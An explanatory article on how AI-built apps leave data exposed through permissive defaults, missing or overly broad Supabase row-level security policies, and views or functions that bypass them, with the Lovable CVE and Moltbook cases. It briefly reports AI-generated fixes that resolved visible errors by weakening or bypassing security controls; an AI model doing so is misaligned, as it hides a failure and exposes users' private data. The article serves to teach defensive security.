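# Insecure permissive defaults in access-control code written by AI assistants

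## How an app decides who may see its data

AI coding assistants are tools that use language models to write software. Some complete a line while a programmer types, and others produce a whole program from a description in plain English. The program often does what the user asked for but also lets the wrong people read or change its data. One common cause is an insecure permissive default, which leaves a database table, server function or storage folder open to everyone until someone adds a rule to restrict access. If nobody adds the rule, the data stays exposed.

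Access control is the part of a program that decides who may do what with its data. In an invented example, a clinic's patients book visits through a web app. The app keeps all bookings in one database table, named appointments, which has 1,000 rows, 20 for each of 50 patients. Each row holds a date, the reason for the visit and a number that identifies the patient.

| Who is asking | Rows they may read | Rows they may change |
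|---|---|---|
| A visitor who has not logged in | 0 | 0 |
| A logged-in patient | Their own 20 | Their own 20 |
| A logged-in receptionist | All 1,000 | All 1,000 |

To apply this, the app needs both authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who the user is, usually by a login. Authorization, also called access control, decides what that user may read or change. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting access to certain information. A login page only authenticates. If the clinic's app required a password but then sent every logged-in patient the full table, authentication would be working perfectly, and each patient would still receive 980 rows that belong to other people.

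In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish authentication from authorization. *CWE-862*, an entry in the US nonprofit MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses, discourages the abbreviation "auth" because it could mean either one. Somebody who asks an AI tool to "add auth" may get only a login page, yet reasonably believe that the data is now private.

An authorization scheme must also handle requests that no rule covers. Under default deny, the system refuses them; under default allow, it grants them. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend default deny under the name "fail-safe defaults", an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Their main argument is about what happens after a mistake. Suppose the clinic's app denies by default and the developer forgets the rule that lets receptionists read the table. The receptionists see an empty calendar and call the developer. Now suppose the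 app allows by default and the developer forgets the rule that keeps patients out of each other's rows. Receptionists can still see the calendar and patients can still find their bookings, so nobody reports a problem. Saltzer and Schroeder write that this kind of mistake "may go unnoticed in normal use". They add that some objects in a large system will always get too little thought, so it is safer to deny access to those by default.

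Default deny makes an app harder to build. Until the right rules exist, screens come up empty and requests fail, and the quickest way to stop the errors is to add a rule that lets everybody in. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated something like this in another of their eight design principles, psychological acceptability, which means that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

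### Broken access control

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes guidance on web security, calls missing or incorrect authorization "broken access control". According to its 2021 definition, which openIMIS's *OWASP A01:2021* reproduces for developers of health-insurance software, access control should keep users from acting "outside of their intended permissions". The definition lists violations of deny by default among the common faults, where access meant for particular roles or users is open to anyone.

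The category ranks first in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), as it did in the previous edition. In the test data that companies contributed, an average of 3.73% of applications had one or more of the 40 weaknesses in the category. The true rate may be higher, because OWASP says its data largely reflects what the industry can test for automatically, and automated tests seldom include a record of which patient owns which row. The figure also covers software of every origin, so it can't be used to compare AI-written code with other code.

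MITRE's catalog, the Common Weakness Enumeration or CWE, divides the field more finely, and three of its entries matter most here.

The simplest weakness is CWE-862, missing authorization, in which the program performs no check at all. MITRE illustrates it with a function that looks up an employee's record by name. The code properly guards against SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a form field, but it never checks whether the person asking is allowed to see the record. In the clinic, the equivalent is a server function that returns the appointments table to anyone who calls it.

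A program with incorrect authorization, CWE-863, checks whether a user has permission, but the check doesn't work. The example in MITRE's *CWE-863* is a medical-records app that shows a patient's history only to users with the role "Reader". The app takes the role from a cookie, a small file that the user's browser stores and that the user can edit. If the clinic's app had the same flaw, any patient could pass as a receptionist and read all 1,000 rows.

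An app may also lack an ownership check (CWE-639), meaning it never tests whether the requested record belongs to the user asking for it. MITRE's *CWE-639* describes a billing page that lists each customer's own invoices. When the customer picks one, the server fetches the invoice with that number without confirming whose it is, so a customer can get someone else's invoice by requesting a number that isn't on their list. Security researchers usually call this flaw IDOR (insecure direct object reference) or BOLA (broken object level authorization), though MITRE regards neither as an exact synonym. iTnews' *AI coding threatens to make common security flaw more prevalent* reports that the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found the flaw in McHire, the AI hiring app that McDonald's used, where it potentially exposed the details of more than 64 million job applicants.

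These entries overlap. MITRE's page on CWE-862 includes a message board that asks for a password and then displays any private message the user requests, without checking that it is addressed to that user. This flaw is hard to tell apart from the one in the invoice example, which falls under CWE-639, and MITRE classes CWE-639 as a subtype of CWE-863. Two competent reviewers could easily file the same bug under different numbers, so a count for any single class is rough. All three classes rank higher in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) than they did a year earlier. Missing authorization rose from ninth to fourth, incorrect authorization from 18th to 17th, and the missing ownership check from 30th to 24th.

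All of them are hard to find because the app works. The clinic's developer logs in with a test account, sees 20 bookings, cancels one, and sees 19. Every feature on the list passes. To expose the fault, someone has to log in as a second patient and check whether the app refuses a request for the first patient's booking, but people seldom think to test for refusals. Saltzer and Schroeder describe security as a "negative kind of requirement" because the aim is to prevent all unauthorized use, which no number of successful logins can demonstrate.

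Sam Shute, technical director of the security firm Bastion, told iTnews that these flaws are omissions, which makes them harder to spot in a code review than an outright error. Software that scans code can also struggle with them. According to MITRE, a tool that flags every function without an authorization check may raise false alarms, because some functions are public on purpose, and such tools have difficulty recognizing custom checks written by a developer.

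MITRE also says that these weaknesses typically arise when a program once used by one person comes to be shared by many. A prototype fits that description well. While its maker is the only user, every row in the table belongs to the maker, so a missing ownership check has no effect until the second patient signs up.

### A server in between, or the database alone

Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who knows which people may enter. Web apps do the guard's check in one of two places.

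In the older design, a server sits between the browser and the database. When a patient opens the bookings page, the browser sends the clinic's server a request with the token the patient received at login. Code on the server verifies the token, identifies the patient and decides what that patient may see. It then queries the database and returns the rows. The server is the database's only client and usually connects with credentials that give it access to every table, so the database cannot make up for a check that the server code omits. MITRE gives the example of medical records, which a database may restrict to one database user even though only the patient and the patient's doctor should see each record.

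The newer design drops the server code that the app's developer would have written. Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, encourages developers to let their apps read and write the data store directly, with a set of Security Rules to protect the data (Willison, 2024, *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability*). Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, offers much the same arrangement, and its *Securing your data* calls it the usual choice for apps that run in a browser.

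In the clinic example, the patient's browser loads a web page whose code contains the address of the clinic's database project and a public client key. A script in the page sends its query and the key straight to the database's web interface, with none of the clinic's own code in between. If the patient has logged in, the script also sends a signed token that identifies them. The database checks that token against its access rules and returns the rows they allow.

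The public client key identifies the project and is the same for every visitor, so it doesn't show who is asking, and finding it in a page's source code is not a leak. The documentation of Expo, a toolkit for mobile apps, describes both the address and the key as "meant to be public" and adds that anyone who has them can query the database. Row-level security (RLS), a PostgreSQL feature that limits which rows of a table a user can read or change, keeps the data private. A developer writes the limits as policies, which are conditions that the database tests on every row, such as "the patient number in this row matches the person who is logged in". With a correct policy, a patient who queries the appointments table gets 20 rows and a stranger gets none. If the clinic never switched RLS on, and the table's grants (the permissions to use it at all) admit the public, anyone with the key can read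 all 1,000 rows.

Supabase also issues a secret service key, which bypasses row-level security and belongs only on a server. The public key gives limited access only if the developer has used row-level security to restrict what it can reach. Security reports often use older names for both keys. According to *Migrating to publishable and secret API keys*, Supabase is replacing the "anon" key with a "publishable" key and the "service_role" key with a "secret" key, and plans to deprecate the old pair in early 2027.

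Neither design is safer in every respect. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Rules inside the database fit that principle fairly well, because one correct policy on the appointments table covers every screen of the app, including screens that nobody has built yet. With server code, developers must write the check correctly in each function that touches the table. But a forgotten check on a server exposes only what that function returns, and tables that no function serves remain inaccessible. In the direct design, a forgotten policy can open the whole table to the internet, with no further check to limit the damage. Many apps combine the two designs. Supabase lets developers put their own server functions in front of the database and turn off direct access if the app does not need it.

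Programmers were getting the direct design wrong before AI tools built many apps. Willison's March 2024 post describes a scan in which security researchers found more than 124 million unprotected records across some 900 Firebase applications. Only 24% of the site owners they contacted shipped a fix.

### Who writes the code, and who reads it

For access control, the important difference between the AI tools that now write such apps is how much of the code a person reads. A completion tool in a programmer's editor suggests a few lines at a time, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. An agent takes a task, such as "let patients cancel appointments", then edits many files, runs commands and corrects its own errors. It works inside an agent harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and checks. The programmer may review the finished change closely or barely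 look at it.

App builders such as Lovable and Base44 go furthest, generating an app from a description and publishing it on the web. Building software by describing it to an AI, with little or no human review of the code, is called vibe coding. The customer might be the clinic's manager, who has never written a program and would not recognize that a policy was missing. The manager can judge the app only by using it, and ordinary use rarely reveals broken access control.

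Shute expects AI to make missing ownership checks more common because, as iTnews quotes him, an AI tool lacks the business context to tell whether a piece of information is for the user who submitted it, for staff or for everyone. He offers no count to support this forecast, and his firm tests software for such flaws. His reasoning also applies to human programmers, who know only what they have been told about a clinic, although a hired programmer can ask the staff. A clinic manager might type "build a booking app where my patients can log in and manage their appointments" without mentioning receptionists or stating that patients must not see each other's visits. A capable model can probably guess the rule about patients, but the clinic has to decide whether a receptionist may read the reason for a visit or only its date.

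## Database tables left open to anyone

Once the clinic has decided who may see what, someone has to set up the software to enforce that decision. In an app that queries Supabase directly from the browser, this requires configuring three settings on each database table: the grants, the switch for row-level security, and the policies.

### From the browser to the rows

When a browser requests rows from the appointments table, the request goes first to PostgREST, an open-source program that Supabase runs in front of its databases to turn web requests into database queries. According to PostgREST's *Authentication*, the program establishes who is asking and the database makes every decision about access. PostgREST connects under a role, PostgreSQL's name for an account that holds permissions, and this connecting role can do very little. For each request, PostgREST then switches to the role named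 in the login token if the request carries a valid one, or to an anonymous role if there is no token.

On Supabase, a request made with the public client key runs under the role "anon" if the user is not logged in and "authenticated" if they are. A request made with the service key runs as "service_role". All 50 patients and the receptionists share the "authenticated" role. This role indicates that a user has logged in but not which user, so the database can distinguish one patient from another only through a policy.

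Once the role is set, PostgreSQL checks whether that role has a grant for the requested operation, such as reading or deleting rows. Without one, PostgreSQL returns a "permission denied" error before running any policy, according to Supabase's *Row Level Security*.

If a role has the grant, the rows its query returns depend on whether row-level security is on. It is off by default for new PostgreSQL tables, and according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, every row is then available to any role with the grant. When it is on, the database checks each row against the table's policies and skips those they don't allow. If the table has no policies, PostgreSQL denies access by default and the query returns no rows.

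A policy that gives the clinic's patients their own bookings takes three lines:

```
create policy "Patients read their own bookings"
on appointments for select to authenticated
using (auth.uid() = patient_id);
```

Here "select" is the database command for reading, and `auth.uid()` is a Supabase function that returns the logged-in user's identifier. The database in effect adds the condition in the last line to every query on the table. For a visitor who has not logged in, the function returns null, SQL's marker for a missing value, and a comparison with null is never true. The policy also applies only to the "authenticated" role, so anonymous visitors have no policy and get no rows.

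The following table shows what the same request returns under four combinations of settings. Wherever it lists a grant, both "anon" and "authenticated" have permission to read.

| Settings on the appointments table | Anonymous visitor gets | Logged-in patient gets |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | An error | An error |
| Grant, row-level security off | All 1,000 rows | All 1,000 rows |
| Grant, row-level security on, no policy | No rows | No rows |
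| Grant, row-level security on, owner policy | No rows | Their own 20 rows |

Only the owner policy is right for patients, and the clinic would still need another policy for its receptionists. The other three combinations are unfinished, but this is noticeable only in the two closed ones, where patients can't see their own bookings.

The two closed combinations also fail differently. A missing grant produces an error message with the exact command to add it. If a developer or an agent runs that command for the "anon" role while row-level security is off, the table becomes fully open. A missing policy returns an empty list without an error, so the table looks as if it has no data. Supabase's *RLS Enabled No Policy* describes an automatic check that flags tables with row-level security on but no policy.

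Querying the appointments table from its owner's account also won't show a developer whether the table is open to others. PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from row-level security, so the query returns 1,000 rows under all four combinations.

Inserts, updates and deletes go through the same sequence of checks, and each needs its own grant. If "anon" has all of these grants and row-level security is off, a stranger can cancel every booking at the clinic as well as read it.

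Policies also limit how the clinic can answer its open question about receptionists. They admit or exclude whole rows, so no policy on this table could let a receptionist read the date of a visit but not the reason. PostgreSQL can restrict a grant to certain columns, but patients and receptionists share a role, so a grant that hid the reason from receptionists would hide it from patients too. The clinic would probably do better to keep the reasons in a second table with its own policy.

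### Why generated tables were open

Two default settings, each convenient on its own, left new tables readable by anyone.

PostgreSQL groups tables into schemas, which work somewhat like folders, and an app's tables usually go into a schema named "public". The name is a convention and doesn't mean that the contents should be public. Until 2026, a Supabase project with default settings granted the "anon" role permission to read, insert, update and delete in every table of that schema as soon as the table was created, and the role kept those permissions unless a developer revoked them. Supabase (2026) describes this default in the announcement that began to reverse it.

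The other default concerned row-level security. Supabase's dashboard, the website where developers manage a project, turns it on for any table created there. According to Supabase's *Securing your API*, a developer who creates a table with SQL commands or through another tool has to enable it explicitly. So if the clinic's developer had created the appointments table in the dashboard, the calendar would have been empty until somebody wrote a policy. Creating it with an SQL command would have left all 1,000 rows open.

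AI tools generally create tables through SQL. Lovable, for example, tells customers that it generates the SQL for tables and policies from their prompts. That SQL has to enable row-level security to protect a table, and it has to define at least one policy so that the app can work. If the model writes only the command that creates the table, the table is open. The table is also open if the model writes a good policy but omits the line that enables row-level security, because PostgreSQL ignores policies while the feature is off. A reviewer who sees a correct owner policy in the code could therefore miss that anyone can download the table.

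Supabase says that when the service launched, a person reviewed each database change and enabled row-level security along the way, so the old automatic grants saved that person a step. It says agents, scripts and AI platforms now create tables too, often with nobody reading the change. This is a company explaining its own default, and it gives no figures for how many open tables came from agents. A programmer who pasted a table definition from a tutorial would have got the same open table without AI. But app builders let people like the clinic's manager create tables this way, though they would never have typed an SQL command and had no reason to know that the dashboard behaved differently.

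### CVE-2025-48757

In the spring of 2025, Matt Palmer and Kody Low found open tables behind many apps built with Lovable. Both worked for Replit, a competitor. Their report became CVE-2025-48757 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public list of reported software flaws.

Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* dates the discovery to March 20, 2025. While looking at a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into personal websites, he found that its database would return the whole table of users, including the email addresses of about 500 people. Palmer raised this on X. By his account, Lovable denied there was a problem, then deleted its posts and took the site down for a time. The fault was missing row-level security. He and Low had first suspected the key in the page's code, but realized that Supabase intends that key to be public.

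To see whether the site was an isolated case, Palmer and Low ran an automated test on the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase. By March 21 they had counted 303 inadequately protected endpoints in 170 projects, 10.3% of those tested. (An endpoint is an address that an app sends requests to, such as the one for a table.) The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, the secret codes an app uses to access paid services such as Google Maps. The showcase's own list of projects was open in the same way.

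The true share of Lovable apps with such faults could be higher than 10.3%. The test covered only home pages, without logging in, so it missed any table that an app uses only on its inner pages. Palmer also assumes that showcased projects were more polished than most. On the other hand, some tables, such as a list of blog posts, are rightly public, and he doesn't explain how they were counted.

The 303 endpoints were not necessarily all open tables. Three of the six anonymized examples Palmer lists are functions that supply keys or tokens for outside services. Row-level security doesn't apply to functions, as Supabase notes, so a developer has to control separately who may call them. The researchers' notice to Lovable describes some projects with no row-level security and others with incorrect rules, but gives no count for either group. The scan is good evidence that many apps exposed data,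 but it doesn't show how many did so because row-level security was off.

Palmer emailed Lovable on March 21, and the company confirmed receipt three days later. He says it never replied to the substance of the email. On April 14, another engineer, at the software company Palantir, independently posted about the same weakness. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, a news report for Semafor, writes that this engineer found people's debts, home addresses and API keys in 47 minutes on several sites that Lovable recommended. This account makes the case more credible because it doesn't depend on Lovable's competitor. Also on April 14, Palmer and Low sent Lovable a formal notice and gave it 45 days before they would publish.

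On April 24, Lovable released a new version with a feature called Security Scan, which checks apps that use Supabase when the customer publishes them, according to TestingCatalog's *Lovable 2.0 introduces Chat Mode Agent alongside Multiplayer support*. Palmer objected that the scan tested only whether a table had any policy, not whether the policy was correct or suited the app. In the clinic, such a scan would catch an appointments table with no protection. It would pass both the owner policy and a policy that let every visitor read every row, and the clinic's manager would see the same reassuring result for either. Lovable has since partly conceded the point, saying that its scan catches many issues but sometimes misses incorrect database setups. It offers a further tool, the Security Reviewer, partly for that reason.

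Palmer went back to the LinkedIn site on May 24, a month after the scan came out. A Lovable employee was actively maintaining the site, and it now charged a fee. It had some row-level security by then, but the rules restricted only logged-in users. A visitor with no login could still read everything and could also write to the table. Without paying, Palmer added a record for himself that the app treated as paid. Because the rules were faulty rather than missing, a check that only looked for their presence could have passed the site.

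Palmer published on May 29. Palmer's formal description of the flaw, *CVE-2025-48757*, lists all versions of Lovable as affected and none as fixed. This is because the case fits awkwardly into the CVE system, which mainly handles flaws that a vendor can fix by releasing a new version. Here the weakness was in the settings of many separate databases. Lovable could change the SQL it would generate in the future, but tables that were already open would stay open until somebody changed them.

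The official entry describes the flaw as an insufficient row-level security policy in Lovable through April 15, 2025, which lets attackers read or write database tables of generated sites without logging in. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the page in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), marks the entry as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer is responsible for protecting their own app's data. NVD has not calculated a severity score. The published score of 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") comes from the CVE record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces.

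That score combines several ratings. An attack works over the internet, is not complex, and needs neither a login nor any action by a victim. The record rates the possible harm to confidentiality as high, to the integrity of the data as low, and to the availability of the service as none. The integrity and availability ratings seem low for a table with row-level security off and Supabase's old grants, since a stranger could alter or delete every row. The score measures how badly an attack could hurt an affected app, not how many apps are affected. In a separate assessment in the record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA says that attackers could automate the attack.

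The record classifies the flaw as incorrect authorization (CWE-863). Missing authorization (CWE-862) would better describe a table with row-level security turned off, because the table has no row check at all. The single entry covers both apps with missing checks and apps with incorrect ones.

Some security experts object to the design itself. Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that web apps should not let users reach the database at all, and that the server should instead fetch what each user is allowed to see. He said developers can set up direct access correctly, but "the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low". The Lovable scan can't confirm that the odds are that low, because Palmer and Low flagged about one project in ten, though a project that passed on its home page may have had open tables elsewhere. Stamos also acknowledged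 that checking permissions on the server can take a lot of computing power. When he was chief security officer at Facebook, deciding what each user could see used more of it than anything else.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and message each other, attracted wide attention in January 2026. Its founder wrote on X that he had not written "a single line of code" and that AI had built the site from his idea of its architecture. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the site's entire database open on January 31 and described the discovery in *Hacking Moltbook*. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same fault.

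Moltbook's pages contained the address of its Supabase project and the public client key, as such apps' pages normally do. Without row-level security, anyone could use the key to read and change every table. Wiz begins its account with the exposed key, much as Palmer and Low at first suspected the key on the LinkedIn site, but explains that the key would have been harmless with row-level security on. Replacing the key alone would have left the tables just as open, because the new key would also have been sent to every visitor's browser.

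About 4.75 million records were accessible. They included login tokens for some 1.5 million agents, which a stranger could have used to take over any account on the site. They also included 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of these, agents had shared working keys for outside services such as OpenAI's, so the fault also exposed accounts at other companies. The number of exposed email addresses is less certain. Wiz puts it at 35,000 in its summary, but later describes one table with more than 17,000 agent owners and another with 29,631 additional addresses from people who had signed up for an upcoming product.

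Moltbook's team responded quickly but needed several attempts.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 31, 22:06 | Wiz reports that the table of agents is open |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| February 1, 00:13 | Moltbook secures messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still change posts |
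| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, among them the product sign-ups |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures all remaining tables |

Moltbook's repair went one table at a time because grants, row-level security and policies all apply to individual tables. Closing the agents table did not protect the messages table, and neither fix protected a table the team had overlooked.

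Anyone may read Moltbook's posts, so the site couldn't simply block strangers from the posts table. For data that visitors read but never write, Supabase recommends granting only read permission, then turning on row-level security with a policy that admits every reader. The database then rejects any attempt to change a post because visitors don't have permission to write. Moltbook's posts remained writable after the first two rounds of repairs, which Wiz proved by editing one. A false post could mislead people, and agents that read it may also follow instructions hidden in it. Wiz's edit was a harmless test message, and Wiz doesn't report whether anyone else had changed posts earlier.

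The evidence that AI built Moltbook is the founder's own statement. Wiz traces the exposure to a single Supabase setting, but doesn't identify the coding tool or describe the founder's prompts. The tool may have left out the line that enables row-level security, or it may have warned the founder about the missing line and got no response. Someone may also have turned the feature off later to make a page load.

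## Access rules that exist but admit the wrong people

A row-level security policy protects data only if its condition is right, and several common conditions admit far more people than they should. A developer who turns on row-level security and then sees an empty page will normally add a policy to get the data back. A scanner that only checks whether policies exist will then report no problem, even if the policy admits the wrong people, which was Palmer's complaint about Lovable's Security Scan.

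Suppose the clinic has turned on row-level security for the appointments table but still has Supabase's old automatic grants. Both "anon" and "authenticated" can then read and change whatever the policies allow.

### Conditions that are too broad

The broadest policy has a condition that is always true:

```
create policy "Enable read access for all users"
on appointments for select
using (true);
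```

PostgreSQL tests the condition on all 1,000 rows, and every row passes. Anyone with the public client key can download the table, just as they could with row-level security off. They can no longer change bookings, because the policy covers only reading.

Leaving words out of a policy usually makes it broader. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY*, a policy with no role specified applies to every role, and one with no command specified applies to reading, inserting, updating and deleting. If the clinic's developer had left out `for select`, strangers could also have cancelled bookings or added false ones. The policy's name mentions only read access, but a policy's name doesn't affect what it allows.

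An always-true condition suits data that is meant to be public, such as Moltbook's posts, and Supabase warns developers against using it for anything else. A scanner can find `using (true)`, but only someone who knows the clinic can judge whether the table should be public.

Another policy looks stricter because it requires a login:

```
create policy "Only logged-in users can view appointments"
on appointments for select to authenticated
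using (true);
```

Logged-out visitors now get no rows, so a test from a logged-out browser passes. But each patient gets all 1,000 rows, 980 of which belong to other people. If the clinic's site lets anyone sign up, a stranger can get the same rows by creating an account. Some apps don't even require registration, because Supabase lets developers offer anonymous sign-in, which also gives visitors the "authenticated" role.

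The owner policy, with its condition `auth.uid() = patient_id`, corrects both faults, provided that the developer removes the broad policy as well.

Rules for writing data can be too broad in the same way. PostgreSQL tests existing rows against the condition after `using`, and new or changed rows against the one after `with check`. If the clinic's insert policy for logged-in users has `with check (true)`, a patient can make a booking in another patient's name. The fix is again `auth.uid() = patient_id`. An update policy needs the right condition in both places. If it has an ownership check after `using` but `true` after `with check`, a patient could reassign one of their own bookings to somebody else.

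People who repair or scan AI-built apps report often seeing access rules that admit the wrong people. Naryzhnykh (2026), in *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security an AI app builder*, describes taking over apps made with Lovable, Bolt and v0, and presents a demo task tracker with policies handwritten to copy what Lovable and Bolt generate. The demo's profiles, projects and project members tables all have always-true read policies. Any logged-in user can also join any project by inserting a row into the members table, so a policy that reserves data for project members would protect very little. The demo illustrates the pattern but does not measure how common it is. SystAgProject, in *Your First Supabase RLS Policy, Without Exposing Your Whole Database*, lists always-true policies among the usual faults in the AI-generated apps it audits, but it gives no counts and runs a scanning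 service.

Broad access conditions are also a quick way to make an app work. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) attribute 8.4% of the vulnerabilities they found to fixes that resolved a visible problem by weakening or bypassing a security control.

A model may drop the ownership condition even when the request states it. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a model translate written access rules into Rego, the language of the authorization tool Open Policy Agent. In the simplest setup, a single prompt contained the rule and asked for a policy that denied access by default and preserved the rule's meaning. With this setup, the model omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the rules that called for one. In a typical error described in the paper, a rule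 about "the assigned nurse" becomes a rule about every nurse. Such code compiles, so a syntax check won't reveal the mistake.

These results don't apply directly to Supabase, where access rules are written in SQL rather than Rego. The ownership rules were also only part of a set of 372, so the 60% may be based on few cases. Still, the model was given the requirement, whereas the clinic's manager might never mention that patients must not see each other's visits.

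### A strict rule beside an open one

Suppose the manager notices the problem and tells the app builder that patients must see only their own bookings. The tool adds the owner policy, which is correct, but leaves the always-true policy in place, so patients can still see each other's bookings.

PostgreSQL has two kinds of policy, permissive and restrictive. A permissive policy adds rows to those a user can reach, and a restrictive policy removes some. "Permissive" here doesn't mean lax: policies are permissive unless the developer specifies otherwise, and the owner policy is one. PostgreSQL joins permissive policies with OR and restrictive policies with AND. Together with the grant and the switch for row-level security, this gives a formula for whether a role can see a row:

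```
visible = grant AND ( RLS is off
          OR ( (P1 OR P2 OR ...) AND R1 AND R2 AND ... ) )
```

P1, P2 and so on are the permissive policies that apply to the role and the command, and R1, R2 and so on are the restrictive ones. Each is true or false for a given row. If no permissive policy applies, the part in inner brackets is false and the row stays hidden. If no restrictive policy applies, the permissive policies alone decide access. The formula doesn't cover table owners and other accounts that bypass row-level security.

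When a patient asks for someone else's booking, the leftover policy is true and the owner policy is false. PostgreSQL combines the two policies with OR, so it returns the row.

Joining policies with OR is useful when different people need access for different reasons. The clinic's receptionists, for example, need a second policy. If a table named profiles has one row per account, with a column for the person's role at the clinic, the policy could be:

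```
create policy "Receptionists read all bookings"
on appointments for select to authenticated
using (exists (
  select 1 from profiles
  where id = auth.uid() and role = 'receptionist'));
```

A receptionist fails the owner policy but passes this one, and PostgreSQL requires only one of them to pass. If it joined the two with AND, a receptionist would see only their own bookings.

This table shows how many rows each person can read under different sets of policies, assuming the receptionist is not also a patient.

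| Policies on the appointments table | Anonymous visitor | Patient | Receptionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Owner and receptionist | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Owner, receptionist and leftover always-true | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leftover always-true, with the owner policy made restrictive | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |

The last row shows a tempting but flawed repair, making the owner policy restrictive. This stops patients from reading each other's bookings, but it also shuts out the receptionists, even if the receptionist policy is added. Anonymous visitors can still read everything, because the owner policy applies only to the "authenticated" role and no restrictive policy applies to "anon". The LinkedIn site that Palmer revisited in May 2025 had a similar problem. Its rules limited logged-in users, while anonymous visitors could read everything.

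The right repair is to delete the leftover policy:

```
drop policy "Enable read access for all users" on appointments;
```

Restrictive policies suit conditions that everyone must meet in addition to having a reason for access. Supabase's example allows updates only to users who logged in with a second factor, such as a code from their phone.

A reviewer can easily miss a leftover policy because the change under review contains only the new one. A developer on Supabase's discussion forum lists leftover policies among the most common faults and says each policy "reads fine in isolation". An open policy beside a strict one is sometimes deliberate. PostgreSQL's documentation uses such a pair to let all users view every row of a table but change only their own. The always-true policy covers only reading, so only the strict policy applies to updates and deletes. To tell the deliberate case from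 the mistake, the reviewer has to read all the table's policies and know what the table is for.

### Row limits do not limit columns

The receptionist policy depends on the role column in profiles, so it fails if patients can change that column. Patients do need to edit some of their profile, such as a phone number, and a developer might write:

```
create policy "Users can update own profile"
on profiles for update to authenticated
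using (auth.uid() = id);
```

The policy correctly keeps patients out of each other's profiles. But policies control access to whole rows, and each patient's row includes their role. A patient who changes "patient" to "receptionist" in their own row passes the check, because the row still belongs to them. The receptionist policy then lets them read all 1,000 bookings.

Leaving the role field off the app's profile page doesn't stop users from changing their role. In the direct design, the database accepts requests from any program that has the public client key and a user's login token, not only from the clinic's page. Naryzhnykh's demo has an update policy that allows this kind of change, and SystAgProject's usual findings include users who can make themselves administrators.

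Adding a `with check` condition doesn't fully solve the problem. PostgreSQL applies the condition only to the proposed new row, so it can't directly compare the new role with the old one. It could require the new role to be "patient", but then receptionists couldn't update their own phone numbers.

Column grants provide the missing limit. The developer takes away the right to write to the whole table and gives back only the columns that users may set:

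```
revoke insert, update on profiles from anon, authenticated;
grant insert (id, full_name, phone),
      update (full_name, phone)
on profiles to authenticated;
```

The first line is necessary because a grant on the whole table would still cover the role column. Without the limit on inserts, a patient who can create their own profile could set the role when creating it. The policy determines whose profile a user may edit, and the grants determine which columns. PostgreSQL's documentation combines the two in an example where a user can change her own real name and password but gets a "permission denied" error when she tries to change her user name.

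No user can now appoint a receptionist through the app, because receptionists and patients share the "authenticated" role. The manager could appoint one from Supabase's dashboard, or the clinic could write a server function that first checks who is making the request.

Some apps store roles in the login token instead of a table. Supabase tokens include two sets of extra information about each user. Users can edit the one called user metadata, so a policy that reads the role from it has the same fault as the profile policy. App metadata is a suitable place for roles because users can't edit it. But if the clinic dismisses a receptionist and removes the role, the person's existing token still contains it until the token is refreshed.

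### Views and functions that skip the policies

A table can have perfect policies and still leak through a view, which is a saved query that apps can use as if it were a table. The clinic's developer might create one for the calendar page:

```
create view visit_list as
select visit_date, reason, patient_id from appointments;
```

By default, PostgreSQL runs a view with the rights of its owner, not of the person using it. PostgREST's *Database Authorization* explains that a view created by a superuser, an account with unlimited rights, bypasses all row-level security. On Supabase, the owner is usually the "postgres" account, which can also bypass row-level security. If patients have a grant on the view, each can read all 1,000 visits through it, although the same query on the table returns 20.

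Since version 15, PostgreSQL has had an option that runs the view with the user's own rights:

```
create view visit_list with (security_invoker = true) as
select visit_date, reason, patient_id from appointments;
```

The table's policies now apply, so a patient gets 20 rows through the view as well. On older versions, Supabase recommends revoking the public roles' access to the view or moving it to a schema that the web interface doesn't expose.

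Developers sometimes want a view to skip the policies. For example, a patient booking a visit has to know which times other patients have taken. With the safer option on, the view would list only the patient's own visits, and every other time would look free. A view that runs with its owner's rights could list every booked time, provided it left out the patient and the reason. Whether such a view is safe depends on which columns and rows it selects, so a check that flags every view with its owner's rights would also flag this harmless one.

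Functions stored in the database can skip the policies in the same way. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's rights, but a developer can mark it "security definer", which gives it the rights of its owner. This one returns the whole table to anyone who may call it:

```
create function list_bookings() returns setof appointments
language sql security definer set search_path = ''
as $$ select * from public.appointments $$;
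```

If the developer deletes the words `security definer`, the function runs with the caller's rights and a patient gets only their own 20 rows.

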